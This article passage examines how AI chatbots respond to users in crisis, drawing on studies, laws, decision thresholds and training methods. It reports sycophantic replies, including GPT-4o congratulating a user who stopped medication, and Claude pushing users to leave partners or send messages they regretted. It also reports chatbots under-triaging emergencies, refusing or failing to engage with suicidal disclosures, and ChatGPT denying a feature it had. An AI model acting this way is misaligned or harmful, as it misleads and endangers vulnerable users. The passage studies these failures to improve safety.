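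Confronting a dangerous partner carries a similar risk. A user might ask for help writing a message that tells the partner what they have done and that the relationship is over. Even if the draft is honest and well written, the partner could learn from it that they have a few hours to act. The conversation itself can also be a risk if the partner checks the user's phone, so a chatbot should ask early whether the device is private and whether the partner is nearby.

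Chatbots sometimes give relationship advice too confidently. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In one group of conversations, Claude labelled partners as abusive or manipulative and told users to leave or block them, and users decided to end relationships based directly on these judgements. The study doesn't show how many of the partners were violent or what happened afterwards. But telling someone to leave without asking about danger can be a mistake even when the partner is abusive, because the chatbot has recommended a dangerous step without a plan. If the partner isn't abusive, it has misjudged a stranger after hearing one side of the story. Even blocking a violent partner can stop the user from seeing threats that would have served as a warning or as evidence.

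### Stopping medication or acting on a delusion

Stopping a psychiatric drug often leaves more time to correct the mistake. After someone stops an antipsychotic, a relapse may take weeks or months to develop, and a doctor can often restart treatment. But suddenly stopping a benzodiazepine after long use can cause seizures within days. Even when a relapse develops slowly, a person who is becoming psychotic or manic may gradually lose the ability to see that anything is wrong, so they may be easiest to persuade on the day they first mention stopping.

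A doctor or pharmacist would ask why the person wants to stop taking a medication, because side effects, cost and feeling well again need different answers. People also need to come off many drugs gradually. Advice to keep taking a drug isn't always safe either, because someone with a serious allergic reaction needs to stop it and get emergency care.

Someone acting on a belief formed during mania or psychosis may resign, spend their savings, accuse a relative of a crime or attack a supposed persecutor in a single evening. Warning signs in their messages include sleeping very little without feeling tired, a sudden sense of mission, and treating ordinary events as proof of surveillance. Clinicians usually take the fear or excitement seriously without confirming the belief, ask about sleep and safety, and arrange an urgent assessment if needed. Some therapists and patients agree on a rule while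 the patient is well, such as waiting two days and asking two trusted people before any major decision.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. In a widely shared exchange with the updated model, a user wrote that they had stopped all their medication and left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. The chatbot congratulated them. A single exchange can't show how common such replies were, and newer models may respond very differently.

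*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence on how well chatbots judge urgency. Two psychiatrists on the team chose which conditions and risks to cover, including psychosis and mania. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 generated 112 cases, and one of the psychiatrists checked them all. The researchers gave each case to 15 chatbots as one detailed message. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time by recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. They had often identified that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect themselves, but recommended slower care because the message mentioned no suicidal intent or violence. They reported high confidence in all 23 of these recommendations.

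In 97.1% of their 786 errors, the chatbots overestimated the urgency, which is safer for an individual but could send many people to emergency departments unnecessarily. The test was also easier than a real conversation because it included every relevant fact and asked for a triage decision. A real user who believes that neighbours are spying on them might ask for help writing to the police and never mention that they have barely slept for four days. None of the study's categories dealt specifically with stopping medication.

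### What users did next, and what they regretted

In a study Anthropic published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had acted on such conversations. The study covers one week of Claude conversations from December 2025. It calls a person disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are inaccurate, or if their value judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. AI models graded the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones so that researchers didn't have to read private chats.

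Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs of actual harm were rarer. The user appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one in 0.048% of conversations, which would be about 720 in the whole sample. The user appeared to have taken an action that didn't reflect their values in 0.018%, or about 270.

In one group of about 50 cases, Claude had written or helped write messages that users then sent to relatives, former partners and people they were dating. Many users regretted it immediately, saying that the words didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. Some had been blocked or rejected. Such messages can often wait, and if Claude had suggested leaving the draft until morning, some of these users might have noticed before sending it that it didn't sound like them.

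Another group of about 50 people had come to believe in conspiracies, surveillance or a romantic interest's hidden feelings. Some sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and the consequences included financial loss and legal trouble. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. Regret is therefore a poor measure of harm, because the people whose view of reality had changed most may have been the least likely to complain.

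The researchers consider their estimates a lower bound, since many users never return to tell the chatbot what happened. Satisfaction ratings don't solve this problem, because a user may be delighted with a message at first and regret sending it after reading the reply. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

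### When waiting protects, and when it harms

A chatbot needs to work out whether the danger comes from what the user is about to do or from something already happening to them, because advice to wait until tomorrow could save someone in the first situation and kill someone in the second.

| Situation | Time before serious harm | What to delay | What not to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal crisis | Sometimes minutes after the decision | The attempt | Contact with someone who can help |
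| Medical emergency | Minutes to hours | Nothing that postpones care | Emergency care |
| Payment to a scammer | Often minutes | The payment | A call to the bank on a number the user already trusts |
| Leaving or confronting a violent partner | Unpredictable, and immediate during an attack | The confrontation, and the departure if there is time to plan | Contact with an advocate, or the emergency services during an attack |
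| Stopping medication | Days to months | An abrupt change, unless the drug is causing a dangerous reaction | Advice from a prescriber or pharmacist |
| Acting on a delusion | Sometimes hours | The act | A mental health assessment |

A suicidal crisis is most like the scam payment. In both cases, the person is about to do something final, the urge or pressure may pass, and a delay gives someone else time to help. But failure is far worse in a suicidal crisis, because a bank may refund a stolen payment. A suicidal person who is safe tonight may also be in danger again next week, whereas a scammed customer can lose the same savings only once.

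A chatbot can't always recommend delay to a user who is deciding when to leave a partner who may be dangerous. Two days of planning may make leaving safer, but staying in the house that long may be dangerous, and the user usually knows better than the chatbot which risk is greater. Asking what the partner is likely to do tonight is therefore more useful than following a rule about waiting.

A suicidal crisis can also become a medical emergency between two messages. When Dana writes that it will be tonight, a chatbot can try to gain time by keeping her talking and helping her contact her sister. If her next message says that she has already acted, she needs emergency care immediately, even if she feels well or has changed her mind. A long conversation about her reasons could delay treatment until it is too late to save her.

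## What should a chatbot do at such a moment, and when is caution worth its cost?

If Dana writes that she has already acted, calling an ambulance is justified despite almost any drawback. Most messages that might signal danger are much less clear. In those cases, whether a step makes sense depends on how likely the danger is and how much good or harm the step would do.

### The threshold for taking a step

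Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Compared with doing nothing, a step brings a benefit B if the danger is real and a cost C if it isn't. On average the step gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C, so it is worth taking when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (B + C)

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed a rule of this form for treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Only the ratio of cost to benefit matters, so any unit works. The values below are made up, and the last row assumes 1,000 conversations in which 50 people are in real danger.

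| | Ask directly about suicide | Send the police |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the danger is real | 199 | 600 |
| Cost if it isn't | 1 | 400 |
| Threshold | 1 ÷ 200 = 0.5% | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% |
| Result of taking the step in all 1,000 conversations | Gain of 9,000 | Loss of 350,000 |

A single threshold for both asking a question and sending the police would fail wherever it was set. Each of these 1,000 people has a 5% chance of being in danger. At a threshold of 0.5%, the police would visit all of them, including 950 who were not in danger. At 40%, nobody would ask them a question, and all 50 people in danger would go unnoticed.

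When only one conversation in 10,000 is a real case, a flag from even a fairly accurate detector may mean only a 1% chance of danger. That is enough to justify asking the user a question, but far too low to justify sending the police. The two steps also depend on different probabilities, since a question is useful if the user is thinking about suicide at all, while a police visit is useful only if the user is likely to act very soon.

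The benefit of a step also depends on what other steps are available. Suppose that talking to Dana and helping her call her sister would achieve 450 of the 600 units. The police would then add only 150, and the threshold for involving them would rise to 400 ÷ 550, or about 73%. If she logs off and nobody else can reach her, the police could again add the full 600, and the threshold falls back to 40%. Crisis lines follow the same logic when they require counsellors to try the least invasive step that works.

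Nobody has measured these benefits and harms, and people would disagree about them. Someone the police have hurt before would expect much more harm from a visit. If a visit would make things worse even for a person in danger, B is negative and no probability of danger can justify the visit. But with almost any reasonable values, the threshold for asking a question is far below the threshold for a police visit.

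### Waiting to learn more

The formula treats each step as a choice between now and never. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed a choice where it is possible to wait and learn, using the example of a natural area that could be developed now or preserved for the time being. Development is irreversible, but preserved land can still be developed later. If better information may arrive in the meantime, developing now gives up the chance to use it. Preservation can therefore be the better choice even when development looks slightly better on average. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

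A conservative response applies the same idea to a conversation. It is a reply or action that keeps later correction possible but is slower, less fluent or less private.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Dana is in danger. Alerting her sister would do 100 units of good if Dana is in danger and 60 units of harm if she isn't, so an alert is better than doing nothing when the chance of danger is above 37.5% (60 ÷ 160). At 50%, an immediate alert would gain 20 on average (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60). The chatbot could also ask Dana first and alert her sister only if Dana confirms the danger. If the delay and the risk of a false denial reduced the benefit by a tenth, asking first would gain 45 on average (0.5 × 90), so it would be the better choice.

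The result changes if Dana is about to leave. If asking first preserved only 30% of the benefit, it would gain 15 on average, and the immediate alert would be better. With these numbers, the chatbot should ask first if that preserves more than 40% of the benefit.

An alert can't be taken back, but neither can a death that might happen while the chatbot waits, so option value is not a general argument for waiting. At Dana's seventh message, the reply most likely to keep her in touch with somebody also keeps the most options open.

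### Asking, slowing down and referring

Asking someone directly about suicide takes little effort, and there is good evidence that it is safe, though many people fear it could put the idea in someone's head. In 2005 Madelyn Gould and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. About half answered a survey that included questions about suicide, and the rest answered one without them. Two days later, the first group was no more distressed or suicidal than the second. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues covered 13 studies, none of which found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts after such questions. A chatbot could still ask clumsily or too often, but fear of suggesting suicide is a poor reason not to ask.

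A chatbot might slow the decision by asking Dana to wait until she has spoken to her sister, or by writing a safety plan with her for the night. In 2018 Barbara Stanley and colleagues compared two groups of suicidal patients from the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals. Over the next six months, 3.0% of the 1,186 patients who made a safety plan and received follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of the 454 who received usual care. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and they couldn't separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls. A chatbot can help write a plan, but it usually can't check on the person the next day.

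The most relevant trial of referrals took place on a peer-support app called Koko. When software classified a user's post as a sign of crisis, the app offered crisis services. Some users, chosen at random, also went through a short automated exchange about what might stop them from using those services. Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock reported in 2019 that only 21.8% of users in crisis said they were very likely to use the referral. Many just wanted to chat or felt their thoughts were too intense. Among those who answered a follow-up a few hours later, the extra exchange was associated with a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. But only 41.3% answered, and those who didn't may have been in more danger.

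### Handing the conversation over

Passing a conversation to a more careful model has little downside, because the user may notice only a slower reply. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. However, the more careful model may need more guidance on how to respond than a warning that the conversation is about suicide.

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models with 3,247 social media posts from three collections on suicide and self-harm. Each model received the post alone, the post with labels describing its content, the post with a response protocol that clinicians helped write, or all three. At the highest of the protocol's three levels of concern, the model had to put immediate safety, crisis resources and trusted people first. At the lowest, it had to respond with empathy and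 avoid unnecessary crisis language. Another model then checked the replies for 29 faults, such as ignoring the disclosure, giving false information or endorsing a harmful belief.

Labels alone often made the replies worse. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, the share of replies with at least one fault rose significantly for four models and fell significantly for none. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, failed to engage with only 1.2% of the posts with the labels, compared with 12.9% without them, but the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. In some tests, models that had the labels were more attentive to the disclosure but gave more inaccurate information, including irrelevant resources and unnecessary advice to escalate.

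The protocol worked much better. It significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons, and in all 24 when the models were also given the labels. With both, 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault, compared with 17.8% to 63.9% when the models were given only the post. Some of this improvement may come from overlap between the protocol and the checklist, since largely the same researchers developed both. Each model also wrote only one reply, and no suicidal person judged it. Still, the result suggests that a detector should send instructions along with its warning.

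A human reviewer can bring better judgement but may need most of an hour, even if OpenAI meets its target. In the Houston study of dangerous suicide attempts, 71% of survivors had acted within an hour of deciding to, so a review that began at the moment of decision would often finish too late. A review that began when the user first mentioned a plan, which may be days earlier, would be more likely to finish in time.

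A draft of China's rules on human-like AI services required a person to take over the conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this logistically complicated and repeats the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that the crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly joins a conversation the user thought was private. A chatbot could reduce that risk by asking whether the user would like a counsellor to join. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

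### Alerting a contact, a parent or the police

Trusted Contact, the optional alert OpenAI launched in May 2026, leaves several choices to the user. Before staff decide whether to notify the contact, ChatGPT suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Any notice sent links to advice for the contact on having such a conversation. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

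This design makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user has agreed to the alert and picked someone who is likely to respond kindly. It also gives users a chance to reach out themselves and decide how much to tell. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside ran focus groups with people who had experience of suicidal thoughts or attempts, and they wanted an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly.

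Few people can benefit from Trusted Contact if they don't know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer who had never used ChatGPT set up an account and received no information about the feature. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after a reporter insisted. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to users who type about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. The company reported good adoption but gave no numbers.

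Offering the feature only during a crisis would also miss many people who need it. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. Someone with this belief is unlikely to name a friend to receive an alert. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency, much as a doctor's office asks every patient for an emergency contact.

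OpenAI sends alerts about teenagers to parents who have linked their account to their child's. A parent can often reach a teenager faster than anyone else. But the teenager may not have chosen this arrangement, and some teenagers are in danger because of their parents.

Calling emergency services has the highest threshold. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. The next month it said that if a user under 18 was at imminent risk, it would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, contact the authorities. Crisis lines treat involuntary intervention as a last resort even though a trained counsellor has spoken to the person. At a chatbot company, usually no counsellor has spoken to the user, and the company may not know where the user is.

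Other companies have mostly used milder steps or restricted access:

- Anthropic announced in December 2025 that a classifier on its Claude app looks for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with helplines.
- Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.
- Meta said that it was blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers and directing them to expert resources, as Fortune (2025) reported.

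Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly repeats its referral, as the study of refused referrals showed.

Restricting access is simple to enforce and prevents some bad replies, but it removes a place where a teenager might disclose a danger for the first time. Anthropic made a more careful distinction in August 2025, when it gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations but instructed them not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

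### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. The law may well cover a general chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

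A company can offer such a chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, the company must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and it must publish the details on its website. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number won't show whether anyone called, and a rise will be hard to interpret. It could mean that more users are in danger, that detection has improved, or that the chatbot is showing the same notice to people who don't need it.

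By September 2026, twelve states had passed similar laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to detect suicidal statements and refer users to help. A few require more, as does a second California law.

| Law | Applies from | What it requires in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements, and a referral |
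| Hawaii | July 2026 | A referral, evidence-based measurement of risk, and measures to stop the chatbot from passing as human when a user seeks crisis help |
| Oregon | January 2027 | Additional intervention if a user remains suicidal after receiving crisis resources |
| California's SB 1119 | July 2027 | For a child at imminent risk, a notice to a parent or direct access to a helpline |

The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) sets out that state's duty, and Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats violations as unfair or deceptive business practices but doesn't give users a new right to sue. It is unclear whether Connecticut's law is already in force, because Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*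 gives a start date of 1 October 2026, while Tobey and colleagues list it among the laws that begin in 2027.

Oregon's law addresses the weakness that the study of refused referrals exposed. According to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), from 1 January 2027 the law will require companies to use clinical best practices and expertise to decide what the chatbot does when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. Colorado and Georgia will also require a procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of a crisis.

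California's second law is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is less strict. If a company determines there is a credible and imminent threat, it can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or a similar helpline. It can't notify the parent if this could put the child at risk of serious harm, and if it does notify the parent, it must then tell the child.

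Both options are better than a phone number at the bottom of a list, but they help in different situations. A parent at home can walk into the child's room, while a helpline depends on the child's willingness to talk. If the danger comes from a parent, the helpline is clearly better, but the company may have no way to know that.

Under the same law, chatbots will by default not remember earlier conversations with children, except for information needed to keep the child safe. Without that exception, a model could miss warning signs spread over several evenings. The default settings also limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, so companies will need to decide what happens when a child in crisis reaches the limit.

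Another California bill, the PAUSE Act, would have required chatbots to interrupt some conversations. Under the version in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), a chatbot would respond to a user's first credible statement of suicidal or violent intent with support, crisis contacts and a warning. If the user made a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed the case. An earlier version set the pause at 20 minutes. The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in June 2026, when its author cancelled three Senate committee hearings.

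The bill relied on the idea that a pause can reduce rumination and impulsive behaviour. But an attempt can continue while the conversation is paused. Dana's fifth message might well have triggered the warning and her seventh the pause, so the chatbot would have stopped talking to her just as she was about to leave. The pause would make more sense if a counsellor were ready to take over immediately.

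### When caution does harm

A chatbot can be so cautious that it abandons the user. When given no labels or protocol, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, failed to engage with 20.9% to 28.4% of the posts in Goel and colleagues' three collections. Llama 3.1 8B failed to engage with 9.5% to 18.9%, while most of the other models rarely failed to engage.

To find the cause, the researchers compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, none about suicide, and identified a pattern linked to refusal. In the two models that refused most often, this pattern also helped predict which disclosures they would refuse. The models may therefore respond to someone in distress using some of the same internal processes that make them refuse dangerous requests.

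On a selection of Reddit posts that included every one Llama had refused, removing the pattern cut refusals and other failures to engage from 34.0% to 0.3%. But the share of replies with a fault rose from 48.2% to 71.9%, and the model mentioned suicide or self-harm less often. The clinicians' protocol improved engagement and the quality of replies. A chatbot can refuse to give dangerous information and still ask the user what has happened today.

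Less is known about how users experience these refusals. Steven Siddals and colleagues interviewed 19 people for a 2024 study of chatbots and mental health. Some felt that safety messages disrupted the sense of refuge the chatbot had given them. Interviews with so few people, most of whom valued their chatbot, can't show how often this happens or whether it leads to more suicide attempts. But the interviews do give developers a reason to acknowledge what the user has said before offering a phone number.

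Unnecessary crisis messages are more common because most users are not in danger. Suppose a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity screened ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. It would correctly flag about 1.3 million people and wrongly flag about 9 million, so seven out of eight flags would be false. Asking each wrongly flagged user a short question would mildly annoy millions of people, while alerting a relative each time would send millions of frightening messages about someone who was not in danger.

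Repeated messages could also lose their effect, as the general fraud warnings in the simulated banking app may have done. A crisis banner could lose its effect on someone who sees it every time they mention an old suicide attempt. The chatbot could avoid some of these banners by asking whether the person is having suicidal thoughts now.

A chatbot can correctly flag a message as risky and still respond wrongly. Someone who has lived with suicidal thoughts for a long time, like one of Trans Lifeline's participants, may find an urgent referral after every mention of suicide no more useful than a false alarm.

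Every stronger step also reduces the user's privacy. In human review, a stranger reads messages the user may never have shown anyone, and even an alert without a transcript reveals that the user has talked about self-harm. Companies can limit the loss by letting few people read the messages, sharing very little and telling users beforehand. But users who know what triggers an alert can avoid writing it.

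Caution may do the most harm by leading people to hide suicidal thoughts. In a 2020 study, Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden such thoughts from their therapist. About 70% feared practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will. Some of Trans Lifeline's participants also held back information for similar reasons.

The threshold formula misses this harm if it counts only the harm to the person who receives an unnecessary alert. Suppose 600 users in danger tell the chatbot, and it helps 20% of them, or 120 people. If alerts raised the success rate to 30%, the chatbot would help 180 people if all 600 still disclosed, but only 120 if 400 did. A safeguard that makes each disclosure 50% more useful would therefore achieve nothing overall if a third of the people who would have disclosed stayed silent.

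This is a good reason to keep alerts voluntary where possible and reserve involuntary steps for the clearest danger, but a weak reason to avoid asking questions, which take little away from the user and can make disclosure easier. Companies could also test how much alerts lead users to hide suicidal thoughts. For example, OpenAI could show Trusted Contact prominently to a randomly chosen half of its adult users and compare how often people in each half mention such thoughts. Fewer mentions among those shown the feature could mean that they were hiding their thoughts or getting help elsewhere, so OpenAI would also need to ask volunteers from both halves how they were doing.

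## Can models be trained to be more careful in these states?

The clinicians' protocol made replies safer by changing the models' instructions. Training is meant to build similar care into the model itself, so that it is more careful when a user is in danger without changing how it helps with an email.

To be more careful in these states, a model needs both a representation, the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes one situation from another, and a policy, the rule for choosing a reply in each situation. When Dana writes that it will be tonight and that she is logging off, a model with a poor representation might treat her message as an ordinary goodbye. Even a model that detects the danger might wish her good night if its policy is poor.

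### Refusal and danger inside the model

Goel and colleagues, who tested the protocol, also measured how well the internal pattern linked to refusing harmful requests predicts refusals of suicidal disclosures. In a random pair of disclosures, one that Llama 3.1 8B refused and one that it answered, the pattern would identify the refused one 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the dataset. For Phi-4-mini, the figure was 73% to 90%.

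The protocol shifted Phi-4-mini's activity away from refusal, so the researchers tested whether this shift explained the better replies. They used 646 Reddit posts, including every post the model had originally refused. In some runs they added the shift without the protocol, and in others they used the protocol but cancelled the shift.

| Phi-4-mini's instructions | Refused or failed to engage | Replies with a fault |
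|---|---|---|
| Post only | 35.3% | 44.7% |
| Post only, with the shift added | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Protocol and labels | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Protocol and labels, with the shift cancelled | 10.5% | 3.7% |

The shift accounts for some of the drop in refusals but almost none of the improvement in the replies. Training a model only to stop refusing could therefore make it reply to suicidal users more often without improving its replies. Llama's results were less clear, because random shifts of the same size reduced its refusals about as much.

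A smaller analysis of 20 inattentive replies from three other models suggests how a model can represent danger without acting on it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, concepts related to suicide risk activated others related to crisis resources, but a separate pattern for writing supportive letters shaped the reply. This fits the DistressBench finding that models could usually identify the reply that met a clinician's criterion but did not prefer it.

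### Practising on simulated patients

The strongest evidence that training can improve the policy comes from Google DeepMind and its partners. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to conduct intake interviews. In these interviews, a clinician takes a new patient's history, considers possible diagnoses and decides how urgently the patient needs care.

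Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the patients. The researchers generated 48,243 psychiatric cases, each with a diagnosis, a history and a personality. Each simulated patient also had a mood, such as anxiety or frustration, and a degree of openness, such as truthful, withholding or playing things down. Before every answer, the simulator updated both based on the interviewer's last message. A patient who felt rushed might therefore deny something that one who felt understood might admit.

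Training used reinforcement learning. The model interviewed the same patient several times, a third model graded each interview, and the training made the choices in the better interviews more likely. The grade came from this formula:

Reward = 3 × clinical score − largest penalty in group A − largest penalty in group B − technical errors

The clinical score runs from 0 to 1 and covers diagnosis, treatment, rapport, history-taking and notes. The penalties were as follows:

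| Group A | Penalty | Group B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending an unsafe treatment | 3.0 | Missing a warning sign | 2.0 |
| Inventing facts | 2.0 | Crossing a professional boundary | 2.0 |
| Settling on a diagnosis too early | 2.0 | Missing a critical question | 1.5 |
| Giving treatment advice too early | 2.0 | Under-triage | 1.5 |

Suppose a model conducts a warm and thorough interview with a clinical score of 0.8 but misses a warning sign. With the 2.0 penalty for the miss, its reward is 3 × 0.8 − 2.0 = 0.4. If it conducts a clumsier interview that scores 0.6 but catches the sign, its reward is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so training favours the second interview. However, only the largest penalty in each group counts. A model that has already missed the warning sign therefore gets no further penalty for under-triage, although its clinical score may still fall.

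The researchers then tested the model on 256 adversarial cases not seen in training. Some patients hid a crisis behind ordinary physical complaints, while others pressed for an unsuitable drug or refused care. The original and trained versions received the same instructions.

| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 30.5% (78 cases) | 12.9% (33 cases) |
| Missed red flag | 10.9% (28 cases) | 6.2% (16 cases) |
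| Unsafe treatment | 6.2% (16 cases) | 0.8% (2 cases) |

Training produced this large improvement with only 2% adversarial cases. The remaining under-triage happened mostly when patients were hiding a crisis. The rates are based on all 256 cases, some of which tested other problems, such as attempts to extract the model's safety rules. The trained model may therefore have under-triaged more than 12.9% of the real emergencies.

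The improvement in interviewing carried over to conversations with people. In one test, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 pairs of interviews, and 15 others scored the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. They gave the trained model the higher score in 46 pairs. But the study ran the 256 adversarial cases only in simulation, and models from the same Gemini family provided the training reward and graded those cases. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna regraded a set of 127 less adversarial simulated interviews, the trained model's advantage shrank from 0.270 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1.

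The trained model also took longer, typically writing 60 messages in an interview with a psychiatrist, compared with eight for the original model. That may be acceptable at a planned appointment, but Dana's chatbot had only four replies in the whole conversation.

### A question that was never asked

Many chatbots have an output filter, which checks each reply before the user sees it. A filter can block a recommendation for a dangerous treatment because the recommendation is in the text. But if a chatbot never asks Dana whether she means to act tonight, the filter has nothing to block, since every reply the chatbot sends may look harmless.

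The trained model still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of the 127 less adversarial interviews, down from 96.9% before training. Most of these questions did not concern an emergency, and an interview counted even if it missed only one question from a long checklist. But an omission can matter a great deal if the missing question would have led a patient to reveal a crisis.

Schmidgall and colleagues recommend safeguards that follow the whole conversation. One is a checklist that prevents the interview from ending until the model has covered the mandatory safety questions. Another is a monitor that looks for warning signs nobody has followed up.

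The checklist works best when the model decides when to finish, as it did in the study, but in an ordinary chat Dana decides. A chatbot would therefore need to ask the most important question soon after the first disclosure, much as 988 counsellors ask about suicide within the first few messages.

### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

A narrower approach is to penalise the wrong action in a dangerous state. Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* for chatbots that help people question distorted thoughts, such as the belief that failing one test ruins a whole life. They trained a small network to choose among ten strategies, including crisis intervention. If experts had labelled the user's statement as high-risk, the network gained 4 points for choosing crisis intervention and lost 1 for choosing any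 other strategy. It lost 2 points for choosing crisis intervention when there was no risk.

These numbers imply a threshold for crisis intervention. Intervening earns 5 points more than another strategy if the risk is high and loses 2 points if there is no risk, so the network should choose it when the probability of high risk is above 2 ÷ (5 + 2), or about 29%. The threshold is higher if intervening also means giving up points for a good ordinary strategy. Asking about suicide has a much lower threshold, so it would need its own reward.

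The network assigned crisis intervention the highest value in 90.8% of 938 high-risk samples but chose it in only 80.7%. Some of the gap may come from the training method, which still picked a random strategy about one time in ten at the end of training. The network chose another strategy in about 181 cases even though, according to the paper, its input included the experts' risk label, so it did not have to detect the danger from the user's words.

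It also chose crisis intervention in 3.05% of the normal samples, enough for false alarms to outnumber real cases wherever crises are rare.

The researchers then used the network's choices to create training examples for language models. The resulting version of Qwen3-8B missed about 31% of high-risk cases, down from 44% before this training. When the researchers removed the safety reward, it missed 64%. Training a model to be a better counsellor can therefore make it less safe if the reward leaves out safety. The evidence is thin, though, because the test appears to have had only 59 high-risk cases, since nearly all the published miss rates are multiples of 1/59.

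Zhong and colleagues also explain mathematically why a larger penalty should help. Imagine a network that chooses at random but favours strategies it values more highly. In a simple case with one safe and one unsafe strategy, the odds of choosing the safe one are

e^Δ to 1

where Δ is the difference between their values. A difference of 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1, and a difference of 10 gives about 22,000 to 1. A larger penalty widens the difference, and the probability of a safe choice approaches 100%. But it never reaches 100% with a finite penalty. At a difference of 10, the network would still choose wrongly about 45 times in a million high-risk moments.

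An enormous penalty would not solve the problem, because the argument for it assumes that the network has learned the correct values. In 9.2% of the high-risk samples, the network did not value crisis intervention above every alternative. The penalty also applies only to states that somebody has labelled high-risk, so it can't train the network to avoid dangers that the labels miss.

### Steering the next word

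A developer can also make a model more careful without retraining it. *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (Cao and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea of dead ends to toxic (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable) text. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. The researchers trained a small second model to estimate how likely each possible next token was to lead to a toxic finished text.

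As in the intensive-care method, a token's probability can't exceed the hope that remains after it, in this case the hope of an acceptable finished text. A stricter version also sets a threshold ε:

Maximum probability = (remaining hope − ε) ÷ (1 − ε)

Suppose the remaining hope after a certain word is 44% and ε is 30%. The word's maximum probability is then 0.14 ÷ 0.70, or 20%, even if the model would otherwise have chosen it 60% of the time. If the remaining hope is 30% or less, the model can't choose the word at all. The method can therefore steer the model away from a harmless-looking word that tends to lead to a bad outcome, which a list of banned words can't do.

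To train the second model, the researchers had a language model continue the openings of online comments, ten times each. A classifier scored the continuations for toxicity, and the researchers used the most and least toxic of each ten for training.

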